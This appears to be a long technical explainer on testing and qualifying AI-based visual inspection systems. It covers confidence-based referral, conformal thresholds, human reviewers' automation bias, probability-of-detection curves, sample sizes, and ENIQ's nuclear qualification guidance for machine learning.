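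A simple method, used in *ProtoAnomalyNCD* (2025) to reject unknown industrial defects, treats low confidence as a sign of novelty. But confidence can rise as the input becomes less familiar. For example, a classifier trained only on scratches and pits might compute the probability of a pit as e^d/(1 + e^d), where d is a feature's value minus 5. If the feature ranged from 3 to 7 in training, the highest probability for those examples would be 88%. An unfamiliar surface with a feature value of 15 would get 99.995%. The classifier has to divide 100% between its two labels, and nothing in its training lowers its confidence on inputs so far from the examples.

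Another approach is to compare several models. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for checking the print on Philips electric shavers. An anomaly detector flags suspicious units, a classifier names the defect, and units with uncertain classifications go to a person. The researchers tried two ways to estimate uncertainty. One used five separately trained networks, whose disagreement signals a lack of knowledge. The other used a single "Bayesian" network that classifies each image repeatedly with slightly varied internal numbers.

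The Bayesian network and the five networks both classified all 16 test images correctly when there were two types of defect, and the Bayesian network's estimated uncertainty from lack of knowledge was zero. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues think this reflects the estimation method and the small test set, not true certainty. With three types of defect, the best Bayesian version got four of 24 images wrong, yet its average uncertainty from lack of knowledge was about a seventeenth of the five networks' average. These averages don't show whether uncertainty was higher for the four misclassified images than for the rest.

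The researchers have not yet tested the whole system, including referral. Its design also has a gap, because the classifier assesses only units that the anomaly detector has flagged. If the detector misses a defect, the system accepts the shaver without estimating the classifier's uncertainty.

Anomaly detectors have a further problem, because defects are also unlike the training data. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with Rejection* (2023) points out that novelty rejection would reject the anomalies the detector is supposed to report, and proposes ambiguity rejection instead. For images, it may help to measure how much of the picture is unusual. In the earlier bracket example, the crack raised one patch score, while the drifting lamp raised them all. A system could report a defect when a few patches score high and refer the image as unfamiliar when most do. This would still confuse a new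 finish with a defect that covers the whole part, such as a missing coating, so a person would have to check the referred images.

### Selective prediction and the reviewer's workload

Selective prediction means letting a model answer only when its confidence is above a set threshold. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) describes the result by the share of inputs the model judges and its error rate on those inputs. Researchers usually call this share "coverage", but it doesn't measure how much of a surface the camera saw. Raising the threshold should reduce errors, but the model then judges fewer images.

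Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya measured this trade-off on 270 clean images of steel defects. Their system referred an image if its confidence was below 90% or if the two most likely labels were less than 10 points apart. (The second rule can never add a referral, because a label with at least 90% leaves at most 10% for the runner-up.)

| Confidence | Images | Errors | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | 14 | 2 | Refer |
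| 60% to 90% | 223 | 0 | Refer |
| 90% or more | 33 | 0 | Judge automatically |

The system judged only 12.2% of the images, and people would have had to check the other 237 to catch two errors. A limit of 60% would have caught both with 14 referrals, but that limit is easy to pick after seeing the answers. The perfect score on the 33 images it judged is also weak evidence, since the 95% confidence interval for accuracy goes down to 89.4%. More importantly, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya reported referrals only for clean images, so the results don't show whether the model's confidence fell along with its accuracy on degraded ones.

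A good referral rule catches most errors while referring little material for review. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a study of blood vessels in medical images, one rule removed 55% of the errors by referring 12.1% of the material. Another removed 80% but needed roughly twice as much review, so the extra review removed less than half as many errors per unit of material.

In a factory, referring every poor image to a person can increase the workload much more than the number of defects found. In an example batch of 10,000 images, 2,000 are poor in quality, and 1% of both the clear and the poor images show a defect. The system finds 95% of the defects in clear images and 40% in poor ones, with a false-call rate of 2% for both. A person spends five seconds checking each flagged image and always judges it correctly. The table compares letting the system judge the poor images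 with referring them all.

| Who judges the 2,000 poor images | Images a person checks | Time | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | 282 | 24 minutes | 16 |
| A person who finds every defect | 2,234 | 3.1 hours | 4 |
| A person who finds 80% of defects | 2,234 | 3.1 hours | 8 |
| A hurried person who finds 30% | 2,234 | 3.1 hours | 18 |

Referring poor images to a person reduces misses only if the person finds more than 40% of the defects in them, which is the share the system would have found. The error rate among the images the system judges is a bad guide to the effect of referral. It falls only from 2.1% to 2.0%, because most of the errors are false calls, even though the system's own misses drop from 16 to four.

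Referrals also come in surges. If the lens fogs and all 10,000 images fail the quality check, reviewing them would take almost 14 hours, and the reviewer couldn't judge the parts from those images either. The factory therefore needs to set a limit on referrals in advance, at which the line stops or the parts are held. Without a limit, there will be pressure to loosen the quality check even though it is correctly rejecting unusable images.

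### Conformal calibration: a guarantee on false calls

Conformal calibration is a way of choosing a threshold that comes with a guarantee on false calls. An engineer collects n sound images that the detector has not trained on or stored, chooses an acceptable false-call rate a, and ranks the n anomaly scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at rank

⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 images and a rate of 1%, this is 200 × 0.99 = 198, so the threshold is the 198th score. The system reports a defect when a new image scores higher.

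The guarantee comes from counting the places where a new image's score can fall. There are 200: below all 199 calibration scores, between two neighbours, or above them all. If the image shows a sound part photographed under the same conditions, every place is equally likely. Only two places are above the 198th score, so the chance of a false call is 2/200, or 1%. Tied scores can only lower it. As *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains, this guarantee is largely independent of which detector produced the scores, so a useless detector can have the same guarantee as an excellent one.

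The "+ 1" matters when there are few images. With 50 images and a target of 1%, the formula gives the 51st score, which doesn't exist, so the engineer needs at least 99 images. Using the highest of the 50 scores instead would give a false-call rate of 1/51, or about 2%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a system for detecting robot failures, omits this correction and treats its error level as approximate.

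The 1% is an average over all the sets of calibration images the engineer might have collected. With 199 images, about 41% of calibrations give a threshold with a true false-call rate above 1%, and one in 20 gives a rate above about 2.4%.

The counting argument also assumes that the new image is exchangeable with the calibration images, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A new lamp breaks this assumption, because the new images may all score higher. Calibrating on 199 photographs of the same ten parts, or on parts from a single morning, might also break it if production varies more than those photographs do.

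There is no guarantee on misses, because the calibration contains no defects. If half of all cracks score below the 198th sound image, the system misses half of all cracks and the guarantee on false calls still holds. Controlling misses requires a separate calibration on defective images. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) controls the miss rate of camera-based fire alarms in a similar way. With 99 defective images and a maximum miss rate of 5%, the threshold would be the fifth-lowest defect score. The system could then pass images below that threshold, report those above the false-call threshold and refer any in between. But the guarantee on misses would cover only defects like the 99 in the calibration, not new kinds of damage.

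### How did a guaranteed threshold perform on real defects?

In August 2026, Deng tested tolerance limits, a stricter method related to conformal calibration, on industrial anomaly detectors. The method requires 95% confidence that the chosen threshold will meet the target, whereas conformal calibration requires only that thresholds meet it on average. With 150 sound images and a target of 10%, Deng's method uses the 142nd score, while the conformal formula would use the 136th.

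On ISP-AD, a collection of factory images from three optical systems, the detectors' average false-call rates were between 4.8% and 6.8%. The method should produce about 6%, since nine of the 151 possible places for a new score are above the 142nd. But the detectors found only between 8.9% and 70.7% of small point defects. The worst combination flagged 8.9% of defective images and 4.8% of sound ones, so it was almost useless even though it kept false calls as low as intended.

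In one of six runs on images of magnetic tiles, the false-call rate exceeded the target, with 97 false calls on 786 sound images (12.3%). The rates in the other five runs were between 4.8% and 9.2%. The method allows for occasional failures like this, but a factory that calibrates only once would not know its threshold was bad unless it tested more sound parts.

A lower target needs more images. Deng calculates that claiming a false-call rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence requires at least 299 independent sound images. With 150 images, the lowest target the method can support is just under 2%.

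Deng recommends considering recalibration after a change of camera, lighting, tooling or material, or when the scores of sound parts shift. The alarm count can help detect such a shift. At a true false-call rate of 1%, a batch of 200 sound parts produces two false calls on average, and eight or more in only about one batch in a thousand. A count that high is therefore a good reason to stop and check the lamp. Nuclear guidance also treats the false-call rate as a warning sign.

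### Do people catch the AI's mistakes?

Referring an image moves the decision to a person, who also makes mistakes. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on AI agents in business, argues that testers should evaluate human review as part of the system. Several experiments have tested people working with AI advice, but none used only images that a system had declined to judge.

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues asked 48 Siemens factory workers to inspect 200 photographs of circuit boards, 28 of them defective. All the workers saw the AI's quality score, and some also saw a heatmap of suspected defects. They took about five seconds per image.

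| | Defects found | Wrong AI calls overruled |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 92.9% | – |
| Workers with the score | 82.0% | 86.4% |
| Workers with the score and heatmap | 93.0% | 96.9% |

Workers who saw only the score found fewer defects than the AI did alone, partly because they overruled some of its correct calls. Workers who also saw the heatmap found as many as the AI. Despite the high rates of overruling, the experiment is weak evidence on whether people catch the AI's misses, because the published accuracy figures imply that the AI made only five errors on the 200 images (two misses and three false calls). The experiment also had no group working without AI.

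Heatmaps can do harm when they highlight the wrong place. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) asked people to look for faulty bars in photographs of chocolate moulds. A simulated AI classified each mould as faulty or sound, and in half of the trials with AI a box also marked the supposed fault. The table shows how often people in two experiments passed a faulty mould as sound.

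| What the AI did | First, no box | First, with box | Second, no box | Second, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the fault, box in the right place | 19.3% | 5.0% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Found the fault, box in the wrong place | 17.2% | 27.4% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| Missed the fault, so no box | 23.3% | 25.9% | 43.1% | 50.9% |

Misplaced boxes were harmful in the first experiment because people searched the rest of the mould less. Eye tracking showed that they spent 0.7 seconds on it, compared with 1.2 seconds when there was no box, and looked at the real fault less often. When the AI missed a fault, people also missed it in a quarter to half of cases. The simulated AI was right only 70% of the time, far less often than the one at Siemens.

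People also leave errors uncorrected when their only task is to check. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, gave trainee inspectors reports supposedly written by an automated aid. The reports described eddy-current images, not photographs, and contained three misses, two wrong sizes and two false alarms. On average, the 68 trainees in the analysis accepted 1.75 of the three misses, and all of them accepted at least one error. Those who accepted more misses had zoomed in on fewer of the marks. The trainees also introduced about four sizing errors that the aid had not made. All of them had the aid, so the experiment can't show how many defects they would have found without it.

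In an older mammography study that Bertović summarises, experienced readers who used the software found fewer of the cancers it had missed or marked in the wrong place than readers who worked without it.

Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated answer instead of looking for evidence. Its size is disputed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found the bias in nine studies but not in four others. All four used experts doing realistic work, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to try hard. Effort also seems to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected the AI's errors less often when a correction took extra work. A factory risks the same result if rejecting a part means filling in a form and passing it takes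 one click.

Referred images are a harder case, because the AI is wrong about them more often. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. These were general questions, not inspection images. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, too small to distinguish from chance. It therefore seems safer for a reviewer to record a judgement before seeing the system's answer. Mixing photographs of known defects into the referrals would show how many of those defects the reviewer finds.

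### Can a person judge the rejected image any better?

Whether a human reviewer can judge a rejected image depends on why the system rejected it. If a bracket has a new coat of paint, someone who knows the product can probably recognise the paint and still see a dent. If glare has hidden a crack, the reviewer needs the part itself or another photograph taken with the lamp moved. A reviewer can help with borderline marks but may still misjudge some, as the trained teams in the NRC's 2018 trials did.

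The system should therefore send the reason along with the image. If the image lacks the evidence needed to judge the part, the system should have the part photographed again or send it to someone who can examine it by hand. Reviewers should also be able to answer "cannot tell" as well as "sound" or "defective". If one part in 1,000 is defective, a reviewer who calls every part with an unreadable image sound will be right about 99.9% of the time but will miss every defect among those parts.

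## How many tests does it take to show reliable detection?

An inspection system that finds all ten flaws in a test may still miss a quarter of the flaws present in actual use. A system with a true detection rate of 75% has a 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%, chance of finding all ten. A convincing test needs enough flaws to make a perfect score by luck unlikely.

### Tests that allow no misses

In the simplest test, the system passes only if it finds every flaw. Suppose the required detection rate is R and the test uses n independent flaws. A system whose true rate is exactly R finds them all with probability Rⁿ, and a worse system is less likely to. For a confidence of C, the tester needs Rⁿ to be no more than 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives:

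n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The inequality reverses because ln(R) is negative. For a 90% detection rate at 95% confidence, the minimum is −2.996 / −0.105 = 28.4, so the test needs 29 flaws.

| Required detection rate | Flaws needed for 95% confidence | Chance that a system with half the permitted miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 23% |
| 95% | 59 | 22% |
| 99% | 299 | 22% |

Passing the 29-flaw test is strong evidence that a system meets the 90% requirement, but a system that meets the requirement can easily fail the test. One that finds 95% of flaws fails more than three times out of four.

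The 95% confidence also holds only if the supplier takes the test once. A system with a true detection rate of 90% has a 4.7% chance of passing on a single attempt, but a 21% chance of passing at least once in five attempts with new flaws each time.

The same formula works for false calls, which is why Deng needed 299 sound images to support a false-call rate of 1%.

### Probability-of-detection curves

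The 29-flaw test treats a hairline crack and a large one alike. Engineers plot the chance of detection against flaw size to find out which sizes a system can detect. The US Department of Defense's handbook, *MIL-HDBK-1823A* (2009), sets out the usual method, and the industrial standard ASTM E2862 covers tests that record only hits and misses.

The tester runs the system on flaws of known size and fits a curve such as:

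ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ ln(a)

Here p is the chance of detecting a flaw of size a. Software finds the values of b₀ and b₁ that make the observed hits and misses most probable.

The flaw size at which the probability of detection, p, reaches 90% is called a90. The best estimate of a90 from a limited sample is too small about half the time, so engineers use a larger figure, a90/95, calculated to exceed the true a90 in 95% of similar experiments.

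The handbook recommends at least 60 flaws for hit-or-miss data, and at least three times as many flaw-free sites to measure false calls. *Influence of Sample Size and Other Factors* (Annis and Gandossi, 2012) tested the figure of 60 with simulations. With only 30 or 45 flaws, the fit sometimes failed or produced a curve on which larger flaws were harder to find. Going from 60 to 90 flaws was often worthwhile, but the benefit of adding more soon shrank.

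The mix of flaw sizes also matters, because a poor choice can make the same system look considerably worse. In one set of simulations with 60 flaws, the true a90 was 0.264 on an arbitrary scale. Evenly spread sizes gave an a90/95 of 0.314, while a set of mostly small flaws gave 0.379.

The standard curve assumes that the system will always find a large enough flaw. If brackets hide 15% of flaws regardless of flaw size, overall detection can't exceed 85% and there is no a90, but Annis and Gandossi warn that the software may report one anyway. The measure of size must also be one that affects detection. In the NRC trials with human inspectors, crack width mattered much more than length, so a curve plotted against length could have been misleading.

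### A curve for AI inspection of steel bridges

Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, fitted such a curve to a neural-network defect detector. They used 239 routine bridge-inspection photographs in which the inspectors' markings showed the crack's length. The network had not trained on any of them.

With lengths in millimetres, b₀ was −1.890 and b₁ was 0.858. For a 50 mm crack, the right-hand side of the equation is −1.890 + 0.858 × ln(50) = 1.47, which gives a detection chance of 81%. The curve reaches 90% at about 117 mm, before any allowance for statistical uncertainty.

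The researchers compared this with two published curves for human inspectors. One comes from tests by Campbell and colleagues, in which people usually inspected cracks from arm's length. The other comes from guidance by the certification company DNV GL, based on data and expert opinion. The percentages below follow from the published formulas.

| Crack length | AI system | People, Campbell and colleagues | People, DNV GL |
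|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 52% | 42% | 22% |
| 50 mm | 81% | 62% | 57% |
| 150 mm | 92% | 92% | 79% |
| 300 mm | 95% | 99.5% | 88% |

The last figure for Campbell and colleagues is an extrapolation, because their cracks were all shorter than 150 mm.

The comparison probably favours the software. Inspectors had already found every crack in the 239 photographs, so the test left out cracks that people overlook. Their markings were visible in the photographs, and the network may have learned to associate them with cracks. Kompanets and colleagues set a very low threshold, at which the system made false calls in 20% of the images. They seem to have chosen it using the test images, which tends to make the results look better. The curve demonstrates the method well, but a fair comparison would have people and software inspect the same unmarked bridge.

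### Adding lighting, viewpoint or surface

A single curve averages over all the distances and cameras in the test. Kompanets and colleagues therefore added image resolution, r, in pixels per millimetre:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −3.446 + 0.881 ln(a) + 1.058 ln(r)

Each resolution now has its own curve and a90. For a 100 mm crack, the chance of detection is 47% at 0.5 pixels per millimetre, 74% at 1.5, 85% at 3 and 97% at 17. Halving the distance to the steel doubles the resolution, so an operator can use the formula to decide how close a drone must fly.

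Buying a camera with more pixels but the same view might not help, because the network resizes every photograph to 1,500 pixels along its longest side.

Lighting type and surface are categories, so the model has an extra term for each category after the first. *MIL HDBK 1823A* recommends inspecting the complete set of specimens under every test condition. If the tester photographs the large cracks in bright light and the small ones in dim light, the tester can't tell from the model whether size or lighting caused the misses.

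Testing one change at a time can miss failures that occur when changes combine. Suppose a system detects 98% of flaws under good conditions, and that dim light and a shiny surface each lower the log-odds of detection by 1. Either change alone reduces detection to 94.7%, but together they reduce it to 86.9%. The system would meet a 90% requirement when each change is tested separately, but fail it when inspecting a shiny surface in dim light.

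### The cost of testing 36 conditions

An operational design domain with four kinds of lighting, three surfaces and three levels of occlusion has 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 conditions. Showing a 90% detection rate with 95% confidence takes 29 trials without a miss in each condition, or 29 × 36 = 1,044 trials in total.

A system with a true detection rate of 98% in every condition has about a 56% chance (0.98²⁹) of passing in a given condition. If the trials are all independent, its chance of passing in all 36 conditions is about one in 1.4 billion (0.98¹⁰⁴⁴), so the test would reject almost every system worth buying.

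The tester may not need 1,044 different flaws, because the same cracked plate can be photographed under several lamps and with different amounts of dirt. Using 29 flaws on each of the three surfaces, 87 in total, would be enough to test each condition with 29 separate flaws. But an unusually easy set of flaws would then make the system look good in 12 conditions at once. Even if each flaw gave the same result in all 12, the 98% system would pass the whole test only about 17% of the time.

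Allowing some misses makes a good system less likely to fail the test. The tester adds flaws until a system that detects 90% of them would have at most a 5% chance of staying within the permitted misses. The table gives the results for the 98% system, again assuming independent trials.

| Flaws per condition | Misses allowed | Chance of passing one condition | Chance of passing all 36 | Total trials |
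|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 56% | One in 1.4 billion | 1,044 |
| 61 | 2 | 88% | 0.9% | 2,196 |
| 103 | 5 | 98% | 53% | 3,708 |
| 142 | 8 | 99.8% | 92% | 5,112 |

A good system now has a reasonable chance, but the test is almost five times as large.

**Testing only the worst condition** requires far fewer tests, but the tester has to know which condition that is. Knowledge of optics can help identify it, since a faint crack in dim light is hard for any system to detect. But a model can also fail on an easy-looking image that differs from its training data. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021), guidance from a European nuclear inspection network, suggests that flaw types under-represented in the training data may count as worst cases.

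A small trial can help find the conditions in which detection is weak. If the trial uses ten flaws per condition, a condition with a 70% detection rate has a 97% chance of producing at least one miss, compared with 18% for a condition with a 98% rate. The tester can then run the full test on the weakest conditions, using new flaws.

**Fitting one model to all the conditions** lets each result contribute to several estimates. Fitting a separate curve to each of 36 conditions takes 72 fitted numbers and, with 60 flaws per condition, 2,160 trials. A model that adds the effects of size, lighting, surface and occlusion needs nine numbers. In the bridge study, one model with three numbers fitted almost as well as four separate curves with eight numbers in total (a mean squared error of 0.101 against 0.097).

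This saving in tests assumes that the effects are additive. If glare is harmless on paint and clean steel but severely reduces detection on wet steel, an additive model will underestimate the effect on wet steel. The tester can add terms for combinations that might interact, though this takes more data, and should check the model's predictions against results from conditions left out of the fit.

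The sensible plan for most systems is probably to fit a model for the whole range and run a full test, with some permitted misses, in the few conditions that look weakest.

### How an average can hide a failure

Estimating a single detection rate across all conditions would take even fewer trials, but it would measure average performance rather than performance in each condition. Suppose the system detects 98% of flaws in 35 conditions and 40% in the last. Its average is 96.4%, and it would typically miss about 38 flaws in the 1,044 trials. That result would support a claim of at least 95% average detection with 95% confidence, even though the system misses most flaws in one condition.

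*MIL HDBK 1823A* gives a real example from conventional inspections of four disks. Analysing the results as one group gave an a90/95 of 3.4 mm, but the curves for the individual disks differed so much that the average represented none of them. When the analysis allowed for those differences, to predict how a future inspection might perform, the a90/95 rose to 20 mm, although the average curve stayed the same.

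An average can also mislead when engineers use it beyond the conditions of the original test. *Probability of Detection (PoD) curves*, published by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes people applying curves measured on pipes to plates, and curves for one thickness to others. The same problem arises if the owner of an AI system tested on matt steel quotes the result for polished aluminium.

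### Why 29 photographs of one crack are not 29 tests

The sample-size formula assumes that each test photograph shows a different crack. A system that always finds half of all cracks and never finds the rest has a 50% chance of a perfect score on 29 photographs of a single crack. With one photograph each of 29 different cracks, its chance falls to one in 537 million.

A common approximation for the number of independent trials is:

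effective number = total photographs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

To estimate the equivalent number of independent trials, divide the total number of photographs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of photographs per flaw and ρ is the correlation between results for the same flaw. If a tester takes ten photographs of each of 29 flaws and ρ is 0.8, the 290 photographs provide about as much information as 290 / 8.2 ≈ 35 independent trials.

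Part of the bridge study also has this weakness. To get at least 60 images in each resolution group, Kompanets and colleagues added copies of every photograph at half and a quarter of its original size. The copies help show the effect of resolution, but they contain no new cracks.

Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, measured how much results depend on the individual flaw. Five people each looked twice at 105 simulated weld cracks in X-ray images, giving 1,050 results. The researchers modelled how the depth at which a person would just detect a crack varied with the crack, the inspector, the pairing of the two and the particular viewing. The standard deviation was 14.9 micrometres between cracks, 4.1 between inspectors and 2.1 between repeat viewings. Differences between cracks accounted for about 91% of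 the variance.

From those estimates, average detection reaches 90% at a depth of about 53 micrometres, but the chance of detecting a crack of that depth varies with the crack and the inspector. In roughly one in ten pairings of crack and inspector, the inspector would miss the crack more often than not, and looking again would seldom help. For safety-critical work, Xia and colleagues point to the alternative of reporting the detection chance for the harder cases instead of the average.

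If software always gives the same answer for the same file, running it again on that file adds no evidence. New photographs of the same flaw help measure the effects of lighting and camera position, as long as the analysis groups them by flaw. The same caution applies to neighbouring video frames, and to cracks that one machine produced in one batch of steel.

### When can artificial flaws count as evidence?

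Real flaws of known size are scarce and realistic ones are expensive to make, so testers cut notches into metal, simulate images or digitally insert flaws into photographs of flawless parts.

According to *MIL HDBK 1823A*, notches may be good enough to check that an eddy-current or magnetic inspection covers the whole part, but not to measure its response to real fatigue cracks. Notches have a similar limitation for testing camera inspection, because a clean, straight slot reflects light differently from a branching crack.

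Simulation can cover many more shapes and positions, but the results are useful only if it reproduces the physics. In one comparison, the X-ray simulator that Xia and colleagues used matched measurements on aluminium to within about 2%. In thick steel, however, scattered X-rays can make up about half of what reaches the detector, and they make flaws harder to see. A simulator that left them out might still be accurate on aluminium but overstate detection in steel. The tester therefore has to validate the simulation over all the conditions the claim covers. ENIQ likewise expects developers to justify simulated data.

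The most direct way to check flaws inserted into photographs is to compare them with real ones. The tester photographs some real cracks, inserts copies of them into images of sound surfaces taken under the same conditions, and runs the system on both sets. If the system finds 80% of the real cracks and 95% of the copies, the copies are too easy to detect. A common cause would be inserting a sharp crack into a blurred, noisy image, so the tester has to add matching blur and noise to the inserted crack.

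The tester should also avoid the insertion software that produced the training images. Otherwise the system may detect traces of the editing instead of the crack. Inserting 12 scanned cracks into 1,000 backgrounds helps measure the effects of surface and lighting, but the test still includes only 12 different cracks.

Inserted flaws that pass these checks can reasonably extend a test to conditions that would be expensive to photograph, but they can't replace a final test on real flaws in images the developers have never seen.

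## What evidence do regulators and qualification bodies ask for?

A company can design its own tests unless someone outside the company has to accept the results. In nuclear power, that is usually a qualification body, a panel of experts that judges whether an inspection meets its stated target. In aviation, it is the regulator. The EU's AI Act adds duties for certain systems in many other industries.

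The documents these bodies use differ in legal force. The AI Act is binding law, but its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, has proposed rules on AI. The most detailed guidance on inspection, from the European nuclear inspection network ENIQ, is advisory. None of the three sets a detection rate that every system must reach.

### How nuclear qualification works

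ENIQ's *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (fifth issue, April 2026) applies to any inspection method, including cameras. ENIQ doesn't intend it as a code or standard, but a national regulator can still make qualification compulsory. Even then, a qualification certificate only supports the regulator's decision and does not amount to approval.

The plant operator first specifies the component, its material and surface finish, any restrictions on access, the defects to find and the performance required. The operator or the inspection company then writes a technical justification, which collects all the evidence that the inspection can meet these requirements. The evidence can include laboratory tests, simulations, physical reasoning and results from earlier inspections. The qualification body assesses the justification and, if it needs more evidence, runs trials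 on test pieces with known flaws.

The justification is needed because a trial can include only a few of the possible flaws. Physical reasoning can extend the results to other flaws. For example, if a camera records enough contrast from a narrow crack in poor light, it should record at least as much from a wider crack of the same kind. But a neural network could miss the wider crack if it looks unlike the training images. ENIQ therefore expects the justification for a machine-learning system to rely more on experiments than on physical reasoning.

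The methodology is a problem for anomaly detectors because it rules out qualification when nobody can specify the types and positions of the defects. An anomaly detector could qualify for a stated list of defects, but not for finding unanticipated damage, which is much of its appeal.

### The four roles of machine learning

ENIQ's Recommended Practice 13 (RP13) explains how to apply this process to machine learning. It dates from 2021, and the 2026 methodology still refers to that edition. ENIQ wrote it for operating nuclear plants but considers the principles suitable for factories and other industries.

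How much of the model needs qualification depends on its role:

| Role of the model | What the person examines | What needs qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Second check | Everything, before the model's check | Possibly nothing, if the two analyses are truly independent |
| Assistant | Everything, with alerts from the model | The model, because its alerts influence the person |
| Filter | Only the areas the model flags | Detection and location, plus any sizing or identification of flaws by the model |
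| Autonomous analyst | Nothing | Detection, location, identification and sizing |

ENIQ concludes that qualification is necessary in all four roles. Even a second check may influence the person whose work it checks.

The model's role in an inspection can matter more than its detection rate. Suppose a model finds 90% of cracks, a person recognises 80% of the cracks they examine, and their misses are independent. If the model is a second check and the inspection team accepts every crack that either finds, together they find 98%. If the model is a filter and the person has to confirm each area it flags, they find 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. A supplier that has tested its model as a second check therefore can't use the combined result to support using the model as a filter.

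### The technical justification and the blind trial

RP13 asks developers to describe the algorithm in enough detail for the qualification body to see how it might fail. They also have to show that the data covers the inspection target and contains representative flaws and sound areas.

The developers should also estimate how much performance depends on the particular training data. One method is cross-validation, in which they divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set. A large spread between the five results suggests that a slightly different training set might have produced a much worse model.

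RP13 separates three datasets. Developers use the training set to train the model and the test set to monitor its progress. The qualification body controls the third set and uses it only for qualification.

This separation prevents a misleading result. Suppose developers try 20 versions of a model on the same 50 flaws, and every version has a true detection rate of 90%. If the versions make independent errors, there is about a 91% chance that at least one finds 48 or more flaws, a score of 96%. The developers could choose that version in good faith and still overstate its performance. Testing it on new flaws from the qualification body would give a fairer result.

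In conventional nuclear qualification, ENIQ prefers to test the equipment and procedure in open trials, where the inspection team knows about the flaws and explains its results. Blind trials can then test the inspectors. Machine learning leaves less for the operator to do, so RP13 recommends a single blind trial of the whole system. The developers must know nothing about the trial data beforehand.

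To pass, a system must typically find every flaw at or above the target size. The trial can also include smaller flaws, which the system is allowed to miss. If the target is a crack 25 micrometres wide, results for 20-micrometre cracks show how much margin the system has.

The trial should include the flaws that are hardest to detect. For a model, these can be flaws that were rare in its training data as well as faint ones. If a model was trained on 500 straight cracks and six branched ones, the trial should include a branched crack even if any person could see it.

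ENIQ sometimes allows qualification without a new trial, for example when a system has already worked in similar settings and the developers can show that the data it receives has not changed. For a camera system, this would mean comparing the lighting, surfaces and image quality at the old and new sites, since identical software and part numbers are not enough.

### Does a frozen model keep its performance?

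Qualification requires the software to be frozen, meaning the model no longer learns. RP13 describes one way to keep improving the software. The qualified model does the inspections while a second model learns from the new data. Inspectors can't use the second model's results until it has passed its own qualification.

ENIQ expects the frozen model's performance to "carry on unaltered in the actual inspection setting". This consistency is a real advantage over human inspectors.

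But a frozen model can still lose accuracy when the images change. An unchanged PatchCore detector became much less accurate on circuit boards under new daylight conditions. RP13 itself warns that performance is likely to deteriorate on data that the training set did not represent well. The "unaltered" expectation is therefore reasonable only for images similar to those in the qualification data.

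The general methodology provides a way to enforce that limit by requiring the parties to identify "essential parameters", the conditions that significantly affect the result, and to state the range in which each may vary. The qualification is valid only within those ranges. For a camera, the parameters might include distance, brightness, sharpness and surface finish. If the evidence covers 500 to 2,000 lux, an inspection at 300 lux is outside the qualification, even with identical software.

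The inspection company also has to check these conditions during the work. Certificates for equipment and procedures can remain valid indefinitely if nothing changes, while ENIQ recommends time limits on certificates for people. The qualification body must assess every technical change, so it should hear about a new type of lamp. But a lamp that slowly dims or a surface that gets dirtier each year might go unreported unless the procedure includes a measurement that would reveal it.

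### Does a rising false-call rate give early warning?

RP13 suggests watching the false-call rate for signs that the model is performing worse. An inspection covers far more sound areas than flaws, so there are many more opportunities for false calls than for misses. If unfamiliar data makes the model less reliable, extra false calls may appear before extra misses.

*Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis* (Elen, Prowant and colleagues, 2025) tested models on ultrasonic data from steel and weld samples. It is research for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and sets no requirements. The percentages it reports apply to ultrasound, not photographs, but the pattern of errors is relevant to both.

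In the tests below, the researchers trained neural networks on data from a steel plate with four saw cuts, then tested them on two pipe sections.

| Model | Test specimen | Flaw samples found | Sound samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Pipe with saw cuts and fatigue cracks | 262 of 270 | 0 of 327 |
| Anomaly detector | Pipe with saw cuts and fatigue cracks | 268 of 269 | 183 of 327 |
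| Classifier | Pipe with fatigue cracks only | 0 of 128 | 0 of 352 |

On the last specimen, the classifier missed every flaw and made no false calls. Its overall accuracy was still 73%, because most of the samples were sound. An operator watching for a rise in false calls would have had no warning.

The anomaly detector behaved more as RP13 predicts and flagged 56% of the sound samples on an unfamiliar pipe. This fits the difference between the two designs. The evidence covers only a few specimens, but one complete failure without false calls shows that they are an unreliable warning.

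More varied training data may help. The anomaly detectors' AUROCs rose from about 60–98% to 97–99.9% after the researchers added copies of the data with changes such as noise and a different signal strength.

A sudden absence of false calls can also be a warning, although it takes longer to recognise. If the normal false-call rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no false calls in 688 independent flaw-free images is about 1 in 1,000. If the system normally makes no false calls, the rate can't fall, so the operator also needs to test the system on known flaws.

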